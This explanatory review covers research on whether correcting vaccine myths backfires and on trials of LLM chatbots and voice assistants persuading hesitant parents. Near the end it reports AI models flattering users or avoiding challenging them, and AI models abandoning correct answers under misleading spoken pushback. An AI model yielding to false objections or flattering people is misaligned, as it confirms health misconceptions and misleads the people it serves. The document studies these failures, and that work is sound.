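Myths that people have not heard before are a harder case. In *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020), Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and Matthew Chadwick found a small backfire in one experiment when people read a fact-check of an unfamiliar claim, but the result did not generally hold up. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* suggests that other researchers found a similar effect because the corrections sounded odd. If a pharmacist said unprompted that a vaccine contained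 no mould, customers might well wonder why the pharmacist had mentioned it.

### How an unreliable question creates a backfire

A question is reliable if people whose views have not changed give the same answer when they see it again. Suppose some parents' settled view of the claim that MMR causes autism is 3 on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). They find it hard to put a number on their view, so on any given day each is equally likely to answer 1, 3 or 5. A correction then lowers everyone's settled view to 2, and their answers become 0, 2 or 4.

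| First answer | Average second answer | Apparent change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 2 | −3 | −1 |

A researcher who looked only at parents whose first answer was 1 would conclude that the correction had backfired, although it had worked equally well on all of them. Those parents' first answers were unusually low, so their next answers were likely to be closer to their real views. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

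One parent in three would give a higher answer after the correction than before it. If the researcher averaged the answers to seven equally unreliable questions, many of the random errors would cancel out, and only about 13% of parents would seem to move the wrong way. This assumes that the errors on different questions are unrelated.

Swire-Thompson and colleagues' review found a backfire effect in 37% of results measured with a single question, compared with 8% of those measured with several. The number of questions may partly explain this gap, but the studies also differed in other ways, including their subjects and sample sizes.

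Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) tested the idea more directly in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*. In two experiments with 388 and 532 Americans, people rated 21 false claims, and rated them again three weeks later. Only some read a correction after each first rating. The researchers counted how many people raised their rating of a claim by at least two points on an 11-point scale.

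In the first experiment, an average of 12.7% did so after a correction, compared with 24.0% without one, so the first figure alone would be a misleading measure of backfire. Ecker's vaccine experiment shows a similar pattern. Immediately after reading tips about medical errors, 20% of the control group had more negative views of vaccines than a few minutes earlier, compared with 5% of people who read the myths and facts.

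The claims that seemed to backfire most also had the least consistent ratings among people who saw no correction. The correlation between reliability and backfire rate was −.61 in one experiment and −.73 in the other. Claims that people considered important did not backfire more often, which counts against the worldview explanation. Ratings can be unreliable even when the question is sound, because people may have no settled view. For example, many Americans probably had no settled view on the claim that Marmite, a British spread, is mainly made of meat.

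Unreliable answers can't by themselves account for the lower intention to vaccinate in the MMR trial, because random errors in a randomised comparison affect both groups and don't favour either. They are a bigger problem in small studies. When answers are noisy and each group has only 30 people, a difference has to be large to reach statistical significance, so significant results tend to exaggerate the true effect. Journal editors may also be more interested in a study that finds a surprising harm than in one that finds no effect.

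### Frightening parents about disease

If corrections can't raise people's intention to vaccinate, doctors might do better to talk about the diseases. Zachary Horne and colleagues tested this in 2015 with 315 adults. One group read a correction about autism, another read and saw material on the dangers of measles, mumps and rubella, and a third read about an unrelated scientific topic. Everyone answered five questions about vaccines before and after, and attitudes improved most in the group that learned about the diseases.

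Nyhan and colleagues' MMR trial gives little support for this approach. None of its three messages about disease significantly raised parents' intention to vaccinate, and two of them increased false beliefs. Among the parents least favourable to vaccines, the predicted share who thought serious side effects from MMR were "very likely" rose from 7.7% to 13.8% after the story of the sick baby. The share who strongly agreed that vaccines cause autism rose from 8.9% to 12.6% after the photographs.

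The evidence against the story is fairly strong, but the result for the photographs only just reached significance (p of about .04) and was one of eight such comparisons. The photographs' effect also couldn't be distinguished from those of the other two disease messages.

The Edinburgh team reported far greater harm from photographs. A week after seeing them, students rated serious side effects 2.17 points more likely than the control group did, on a scale from 1 to 6. That would be a surprisingly large effect for a few pictures and a list of symptoms. Ecker and colleagues used the same materials with more people and found no harm and no detectable benefit.

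Horne and colleagues may have found a different result from the MMR trial because they used different questions. A woman who reads about a baby with measles might become more favourable to vaccination in general but temporarily more anxious about anything that could hurt a baby, including side effects. Horne and colleagues' questions would measure her change of attitude, whereas the questions in the MMR trial were specifically about side effects, autism and plans to vaccinate. The trial also had little room to show a benefit, because parents with favourable attitudes were already very likely to choose MMR.

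Horne's study also shows regression to the mean. People who began with the most favourable attitudes became less favourable, which the researchers attributed to regression. Those who began with the least favourable attitudes improved most, but regression would have exaggerated their improvement. Cornelia Betsch and colleagues thought the five questions measured different things, so they reanalysed the data one question at a time. They recommended concentrating on people who were undecided about vaccines.

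### What is left of the effect, and for whom

Meta-analyses, which combine many experiments, have found that corrections generally make beliefs more accurate. Nyhan adds that the benefit is smaller for real political issues, and that published studies may overstate it. For vaccines, the clearest reports of a correction strengthening a false belief come from the two small Edinburgh studies, and the larger replication contradicts them. Parents and doctors therefore have little reason to fear that saying "MMR does not cause autism" will make anyone believe the opposite.

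The possible fall in intention to vaccinate is harder to dismiss because it appeared in two national surveys, in groups the researchers expected to resist correction. Haglin did not find it for flu vaccines. For MMR, the largest contradictory study I know of is Ecker's experiment, which is weaker evidence on this point than it first seems.

Only about 25 people in its high-concern third received each message. The fall among lukewarm parents in the MMR trial was equivalent to about 0.56 standard deviations, and a comparison between groups of 25 would fail to detect an effect that size about half the time.

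If corrections do lower intention, the evidence suggests they do so among parents with mixed feelings who mostly plan to vaccinate, and among adults who worry a lot about side effects. There is much less evidence about committed opponents. Someone who has already decided against MMR can hardly become less likely to choose it, and Ecker and colleagues describe their participants as relatively low in scepticism. To find out how corrections affect firm refusers, researchers would need to recruit several hundred of them and measure beliefs and plans with several questions each.

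Skeptical Science's *The Debunking Handbook 2020* concludes that worldview backfire is not a good enough reason to avoid correcting false claims. The MMR trial gives doctors another reason to follow a correction about autism by asking what else is worrying the parent. None of these studies tested this approach, because their participants read a message and had no one to discuss it with.

Even if corrections usually work, many people still believe vaccine myths. Nyhan argues that the benefits of a correction often fade, and that politicians and the media keep repeating the false claim. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, for instance, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 belief had returned to its earlier level.

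Many people also never see the correction. Before the 2016 US election, fact-checkers examined some articles from untrustworthy websites, but only 3% of the people who read one of those articles also read the fact-check. A parent who reads a good answer about vaccines and autism may still hear again that the two are linked, from a friend or a politician, before her baby's next appointment.

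## Whether conversation with an AI works better than a single answer

The parents in the MMR trial had no way to tell the researchers what else worried them about the vaccine. In a conversation, a doctor or an AI system can ask what worries a parent, answer that concern, and continue the discussion if the parent objects.

Parents' reasons for not vaccinating a child vary enough that a single answer won't address them all. Before testing a chatbot in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) asked 1,297 parents to rate thirteen reasons for not having vaccinated a child against HPV, from 0 (not at all important) to 100 (extremely important). Side effects averaged 70, but "it being a family decision" averaged 68 and the child not being sexually active averaged 65. A father who sees no hurry to vaccinate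 his 12-year-old daughter needs to hear that the vaccine works best before any contact with the virus, which a leaflet about side effects wouldn't tell him.

### Two ways of interviewing a hesitant parent

Motivational interviewing is a counselling method for people who are unsure whether to change. The psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed it, at first for people with drinking problems. The counsellor avoids arguing and asks questions that lead people to state their own reasons for changing. *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant* (Li et al., 2025) lists the method's four processes as engaging, focusing, evoking and planning. To share a fact, the counsellor first asks what the person already knows, then offers the fact and asks what they think of it.

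The empathetic refutational interview, which Dawn Holford and colleagues designed for health workers, gives them more room to correct a false belief. The health worker asks about the concern, affirms whatever is reasonable in it, explains why the misconception is wrong, and then gives facts about the vaccine. The affirmation depends on the attitude root behind the concern, such as fear or distrust.

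Suppose a nurse tries this with the mother who is uneasy about three vaccines in one injection. The nurse asks what bothers her about the combination, and she says that three at once must be too much for a one-year-old. "It makes sense to want to be sure he can cope," the nurse says, and asks if she would like to hear what doctors know about that. The mother says yes, and the nurse explains that a baby's immune system deals with far more than three germs on an ordinary day, and that separate injections would leave him unprotected against some of the diseases for longer. The mother objects that her friend's son had a fever after his MMR. The nurse agrees that some children do, usually a week or so later, and tells her when she should call a doctor. The nurse waits until after this to talk about how well the vaccine prevents measles.

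A motivational interviewer would have explained less about immune systems and asked her more questions, such as what she would want for her son if measles reached his nursery.

A leaflet could contain all the nurse's facts, but the mother would have to find the ones that apply to her. The nurse's admission about fever may also help the mother trust her. It is less certain that listening to people makes them easier to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites *Listen for a change?*, a field experiment in which good listening did not increase persuasion.

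### Three minutes with a chatbot or a leaflet

Sehgal and colleagues recruited parents online in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom in March and April 2025. Each had a child old enough for the HPV vaccine who had not received it, or whose vaccination status the parent didn't know. JAMA Network Open published the trial in June 2026, according to Penn LDI's *How the U.S. Can Regulate AI Without Stifling Health Care Innovation*.

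About a week after a first survey, the researchers randomly assigned parents to four groups. One saw no message. Another spent at least three minutes reading official material from their own country's health agency, around 600 words long. The other two groups exchanged typed messages with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, also for at least three minutes. The researchers told the chatbot to persuade parents to vaccinate, and gave it each parent's top-rated reason for not having done so. The "default" chatbot wrote in the model's usual style, often with bullet points. The "conversational" one was limited to three sentences at a time.

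Parents then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to vaccinate the child within 12 months. Their ratings had started at an average of 27. The table gives each group's gain in points over the group that saw no message, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant gain.

| Group | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official written material | 13.5* | 6.1* | 5.9* |
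| Default chatbot | 12.1* | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Conversational chatbot | 8.4* | 3.8* | 3.0 |

The immediate gains were 0.53 standard deviations for the written material, 0.48 for the default chatbot and 0.33 for the conversational chatbot. The gain from the written material was significantly larger than that from the conversational chatbot (p = .023), but not significantly larger than that from the default chatbot.

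At 45 days, only the written material still had a significant effect, but this doesn't establish that its effect lasts longer than the chatbot's. The default chatbot's gain of 3.7 points narrowly missed significance (p = .053) and was only 2.2 points below the written material's, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .283). The true difference could plausibly be anything from 6 points in favour of the written material to about 2 in favour of the chatbot. Sehgal and colleagues had planned for 431 parents per group but had only about 324, which made small differences harder to detect.

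None of the three approaches detectably raised reported vaccinations. For the default chatbot, the odds of vaccination by 45 days were 1.72 times those in the no-message group, but the confidence interval ran from 0.89 to 3.31. If 7 in 100 children in the no-message group had been vaccinated, the interval would be consistent with anything from 6 to 20 in 100 in the chatbot group. The trial is therefore weak evidence either way about vaccination. Parents' general hesitancy about vaccines and their plans for flu and COVID-19 vaccines did not change either.

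The trial may overstate how well the chatbots worked. Of the parents who opened the second survey, 39 in the default group and 33 in the conversational group left before rating their intention, compared with 9 in the group given written material. Some may have left because the chatbot annoyed them. The researchers estimated the missing answers statistically, but that works only if the parents who left resembled those who stayed in ways the surveys measured.

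### Why the conversations added so little

The parents typed only 63 words on average, while the default chatbot produced 821 and the conversational one 373. For many parents, using the default version must have been much like reading a leaflet with a question at the end.

In one conversation the researchers published, a parent wrote that their daughter had not been offered the vaccine and that they thought schools gave it. The parent wasn't opposed to the vaccine and only lacked an appointment. The chatbot explained how to check with the school or arrange the vaccine through a doctor, and then answered a question about side effects. A leaflet could not have responded to the parent's messages in this way.

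The other published conversation went less well. The chatbot opened, as instructed, by mentioning that other parents had worries. The parent then asked three times what those worries were, and in its last answer the chatbot brought up the false idea that vaccines cause infertility. Thorson's concern about spreading a claim by correcting it applies here too, although the CDC material in the same trial also had a heading denying fertility problems.

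The analysis of the conversations can't show which techniques worked. Another AI model rated how closely the chatbots followed motivational interviewing. The chatbots shared knowledge often, affirmed and reflected moderately often, and seldom summarised what the parent had told them. Parents' intention to vaccinate tended to be higher after conversations with more affirmation, and lower after those with more active listening or personalised empathy. The parents' reluctance may explain the second result, because a chatbot has more to listen to when a parent has more objections.

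### From conspiracy theories to vaccines

Much of the hope for AI conversations comes from a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. People described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. The comparison group talked to the AI about an unrelated subject, so the experiment could not show whether a well-written article would have reduced belief as much.

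*Just the Facts* (2026), by the same three researchers, tests parts of the method separately. In one version, the AI has to persuade without evidence or rational argument. In another, it only informs, and in a third it gives much shorter replies. If belief falls less when one part is removed, that part contributed to the effect. The vaccine trials have not yet made these comparisons.

The closest equivalent for vaccines is *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent*, a trial with 7,368 Americans in October 2025. All of them had unvaccinated children or no children yet, and rated their intention to vaccinate below 75 out of 100. Some discussed the HPV vaccine with GPT-4 Turbo, some read a CDC brochure, and the rest talked to the AI about something else.

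Compared with that last group, the conversation raised intention by 9.7 points for sons and 7.7 for daughters. The brochure raised it by 8.0 and 5.5. The differences between the two, 1.7 and 2.2 points, were not significant, even though this trial had several times as many people as Sehgal's. Increases of more than 30 points were more common after the conversation, but the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data. Perhaps talking works very well for a minority whose objection the AI resolves.

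In an earlier American trial, a GPT-4 chatbot did better than a CDC brochure. But Sehgal and colleagues point out that parents spent much longer with the chatbot than with the brochure, and answered the final questions in the same session.

Results on politics are more favourable to conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that talking with GPT-4o changed the opinions of UK adults by 2.94 percentage points more than a single message from the same model, an advantage of 41%. The single message must therefore have moved opinions by about

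2.94 / 0.41 = 7.2 points

and the conversation by about 10.1, so the message alone achieved roughly 70% of the effect. These conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Their subjects were also political issues on which many participants may have had no fixed view, and health agencies have had years to refine what they write about HPV. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between interactive and one-shot AI persuasion, but it had only four interactive set-ups to compare with eight one-shot ones.

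### The trials that favour chatbots

The most impressive result comes from a trial in China, reported in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (2025). Hou, Wu and colleagues randomly assigned 180 school classes to either usual care or two weeks' access to an HPV chatbot, which used GPT-4 and drew its answers from a database that public health experts had checked. By the end, 7.1% of the 1,294 parents in the chatbot group had booked or obtained the vaccine for their daughters, compared with 1.8% of the 1,377 in the control group.

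Most of these were appointments. In the chatbot group, 75 parents had an appointment and 17 daughters had received a dose, compared with 24 and 1 in the control group. The researchers checked doses against official records but took parents' word for appointments. They counted appointments because the vaccine most parents wanted was scarce, with waits of six months or more.

The chatbot doesn't seem to have changed parents' minds about the vaccine. About three quarters were willing to vaccinate before the trial, and willingness fell slightly in both groups. Confidence in the vaccine rose a little in both groups, with no significant difference between them. But the chatbot group's knowledge improved, and 49% of them consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% of the control group. All the extra bookings could have come from parents who already wanted the vaccine and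 found out how to get it.

Reminders may have helped as well. Hou and colleagues sent the chatbot group a link every four days, and they acknowledge that this alone may have kept the vaccine on parents' minds. The control group received nothing comparable.

*A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this problem better, because everyone in the trial heard from a chatbot once a month for four sessions. The 374 participants were Hong Kong residents aged 65 or over, who could get the vaccine for free. It protects against a bacterium that causes pneumonia. In one group, the chatbot asked people whether they intended to be vaccinated and chose a video to match their answer. It gave those who were ready the address and opening hours of a nearby hospital, and asked them to choose a time and place. The other group received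 a standard video. A year after the sessions ended, 29.4% of the first group and 18.7% of the second had been vaccinated. Everyone who reported a vaccination sent a photograph of the receipt.

This is the best evidence that a chatbot can increase vaccination, but it provides little evidence that conversation itself helps. The chatbot followed fixed rules and answered questions by matching keywords to a database. Only 70 of the 187 people in the first group asked it anything. More people in that group also completed at least one session (80% versus 58%), so they may simply have seen more of the material.

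The trial that most deliberately followed motivational interviewing had the weakest result. Li and colleagues tested a five-week course on COVID-19 vaccines with 177 hesitant adults in Hong Kong. Each weekly module took about an hour and ended with a chatbot conversation. The control group received weekly links to government websites. The change in vaccine hesitancy, the main outcome, did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = .27).

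Just after the course, the chatbot group scored 1.4 points higher on readiness to be vaccinated (on a scale from 0 to 10) and 11.5 points higher on trust in the government's vaccine information (out of 100). Both differences barely reached significance (p = .048 and .049), and neither was significant three months later. The researchers also removed what they call "the 30% top outliers" from the outcome data, which is unusual and matters when results are this close to the threshold. One participant complained that the conversations were long and repetitive. Others saw little need for another dose now that the worst of the pandemic had passed, and 78% of participants had already had three doses.

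### What could explain the split

| Vaccine and place | Compared with | Contact | Starting point | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPV; US, Canada, UK | Official written material | At least 3 minutes, once | Intention 27 out of 100 | No advantage for the chatbots |
| HPV; US | CDC brochure | One brief conversation | Intention below 75 out of 100 | No significant advantage |
| HPV; China | Usual care | Two weeks' access, with reminders | 74% of the chatbot group willing | 7.1% against 1.8% booked or vaccinated |
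| Pneumococcal; Hong Kong | Standard video | Up to four monthly sessions | 62% had no plan to be vaccinated within a year | 29.4% against 18.7% vaccinated |
| COVID-19; Hong Kong | Links to government websites | About an hour a week for five weeks | Moderately hesitant | No significant difference in hesitancy |

A chatbot's measured benefit depends on what it is compared with. Sehgal's default chatbot raised intention by 12 points compared with no message, but did about a point worse than the leaflet. Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* quotes Sehgal as saying that a very weak comparison would have made a positive result easy to find. The Chinese trial compared a chatbot plus reminders with no chatbot or reminders, so a leaflet sent every four days might have produced some of the same bookings.

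Longer contact did not consistently produce better results. The five-week course did not significantly reduce hesitancy, while three minutes of contact temporarily raised intention. In the Chinese trial, parents typically visited the chatbot once, and half of all sessions lasted less than three minutes. Those parents chose when to ask and may have done so when they were thinking about an appointment, whereas Sehgal's participants were instructed to chat as part of a survey.

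Parents' initial attitudes and the outcomes researchers measured probably matter more. Many parents in the Chinese trial were willing to vaccinate and needed practical information, which a chatbot can supply in a minute or two. The parents in Sehgal's study were mostly unwilling, and the researchers asked mainly about intention.

A chatbot may also need different methods to change behaviour than to change opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation style, and found that the combinations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. In a second study, giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting them to sign a petition. The result may not apply to vaccination, which takes an appointment and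 perhaps a day off work, while signing a petition takes seconds. But it fits the Chinese trial, where bookings rose and willingness did not.

Researchers could test what conversation itself adds by sending the same leaflet, reminders and booking link to two groups of reluctant parents and giving only one group a chatbot. They could then compare the two groups' vaccination records a year later.

### Speaking instead of typing

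None of these trials put vaccine-hesitant people in a live spoken conversation with an AI. Participants in both American HPV trials and the COVID-19 trial typed. The Chinese chatbot ran in the messaging app WeChat and in web browsers. Older people in the pneumococcal trial could send voice messages, but the chatbot answered their questions in writing.

Like the 2021 Alexa study, the closest vaccine study that used audio played recordings to participants. According to NJIT's *Voice Assistants 'Like Us' Affect How Users Process Misinformation, Study Suggests*, 401 people listened to a voice assistant give false information about COVID-19. Of the 108 who were unvaccinated, 41 then said they would get vaccinated, 25 of whom had heard an assistant whose personality resembled their own. The researchers had expected a similar assistant to make misinformation more believable. They suggest that people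 listened to it more carefully and so noticed the attempt to persuade them.

That would be remarkable if it held up, but the study had no comparison group that heard accurate information and none that heard no information. Some of the 41 may have been planning to get vaccinated anyway, or may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers want the study repeated before anyone acts on it.

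Talking aloud with an AI can change opinions on other subjects. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people in the UK either talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for about ten minutes or recorded their own views alone. Participants rated feminism from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Compared with the recording group, ratings were 0.96 points lower among people who talked with an AI that argued feminism had not gone far enough, 0.38 points higher with one that argued it had gone too far, and 0.37 points lower with one that had no assigned position.

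People rated the AI about equally persuasive in all three conversations, although it changed their opinions by different amounts. A researcher who only asked parents how convincing an assistant sounded could therefore badly misjudge how much it changed their minds. The AI also flattered nearly everyone or avoided challenging them. This made people rate it as more persuasive but had no detectable link to whether they changed their minds.

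Frantzi and colleagues did not test a typed version, and they describe the evidence comparing voice with text as sparse. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that both spoken and typed conversations changed opinions more than conversations on control topics did. But the spoken group had only 24 people, and they could read a transcript as they talked, which people using a smart speaker usually can't do.

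Older marketing research gives little reason to expect voice to be more persuasive than text. In *Is voice really persuasive?* (2022), an experiment with 450 people, a text assistant unexpectedly seemed more human than a voice assistant. Listening also took more mental effort than reading, which could make people more aware that the assistant was trying to sell them something. Synthetic voices have improved since then, which may matter. In *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents*, Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues describe earlier comparisons as mixed and suggest that the quality of the synthetic voice strongly affects how people respond. Their own voice agent seemed more human when its intonation matched the structure of what it said.

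Long answers are impractical for a voice assistant. At 150 words a minute, the default chatbot's 821 words would take about five and a half minutes to hear, and few people would sit through its lists. A voice assistant would have to talk more like the conversational chatbot, whose 373 words would take two and a half minutes, but that version had the smallest immediate effect in Sehgal's trial.

### Whether the answers are right

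In the typed vaccine trials, the AI made few factual errors. In *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent*, a second AI model with web search checked all 15,559 of the first model's claims and judged about 60 (0.4%) medically inaccurate. A clinician who reviewed 50 evidence-heavy replies from Sehgal's chatbots found no errors. Both trials used models that are now old and dealt with a vaccine on which official sources largely agreed. A question about autism would be a harder test, since the CDC's page now casts doubt on the evidence.

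Speech seems to make AI models slightly less accurate. *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (2026) found a small drop in accuracy when a model was given medical exam questions aloud instead of in writing. But exam questions are carefully worded, while a parent talking over a crying baby might leave out the child's age, and the assistant might not ask for it.

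A bigger worry is that AI models may abandon an answer when the user pushes back. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) tested this with misleading challenges and found that models gave in more often when both the question and the challenge were spoken than when the user typed the challenge. The researchers suspect that models retain spoken information less reliably and give spoken objections more weight.

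These experiments tested AI models directly. On a smart speaker, other software may also decide which sources the model consults and how long it can talk, so Alexa+ or Gemini may respond differently. But if the mother says she is sure three vaccines at once are too much for her son and the assistant gives way, it will have confirmed her mistake, which a leaflet could not do.
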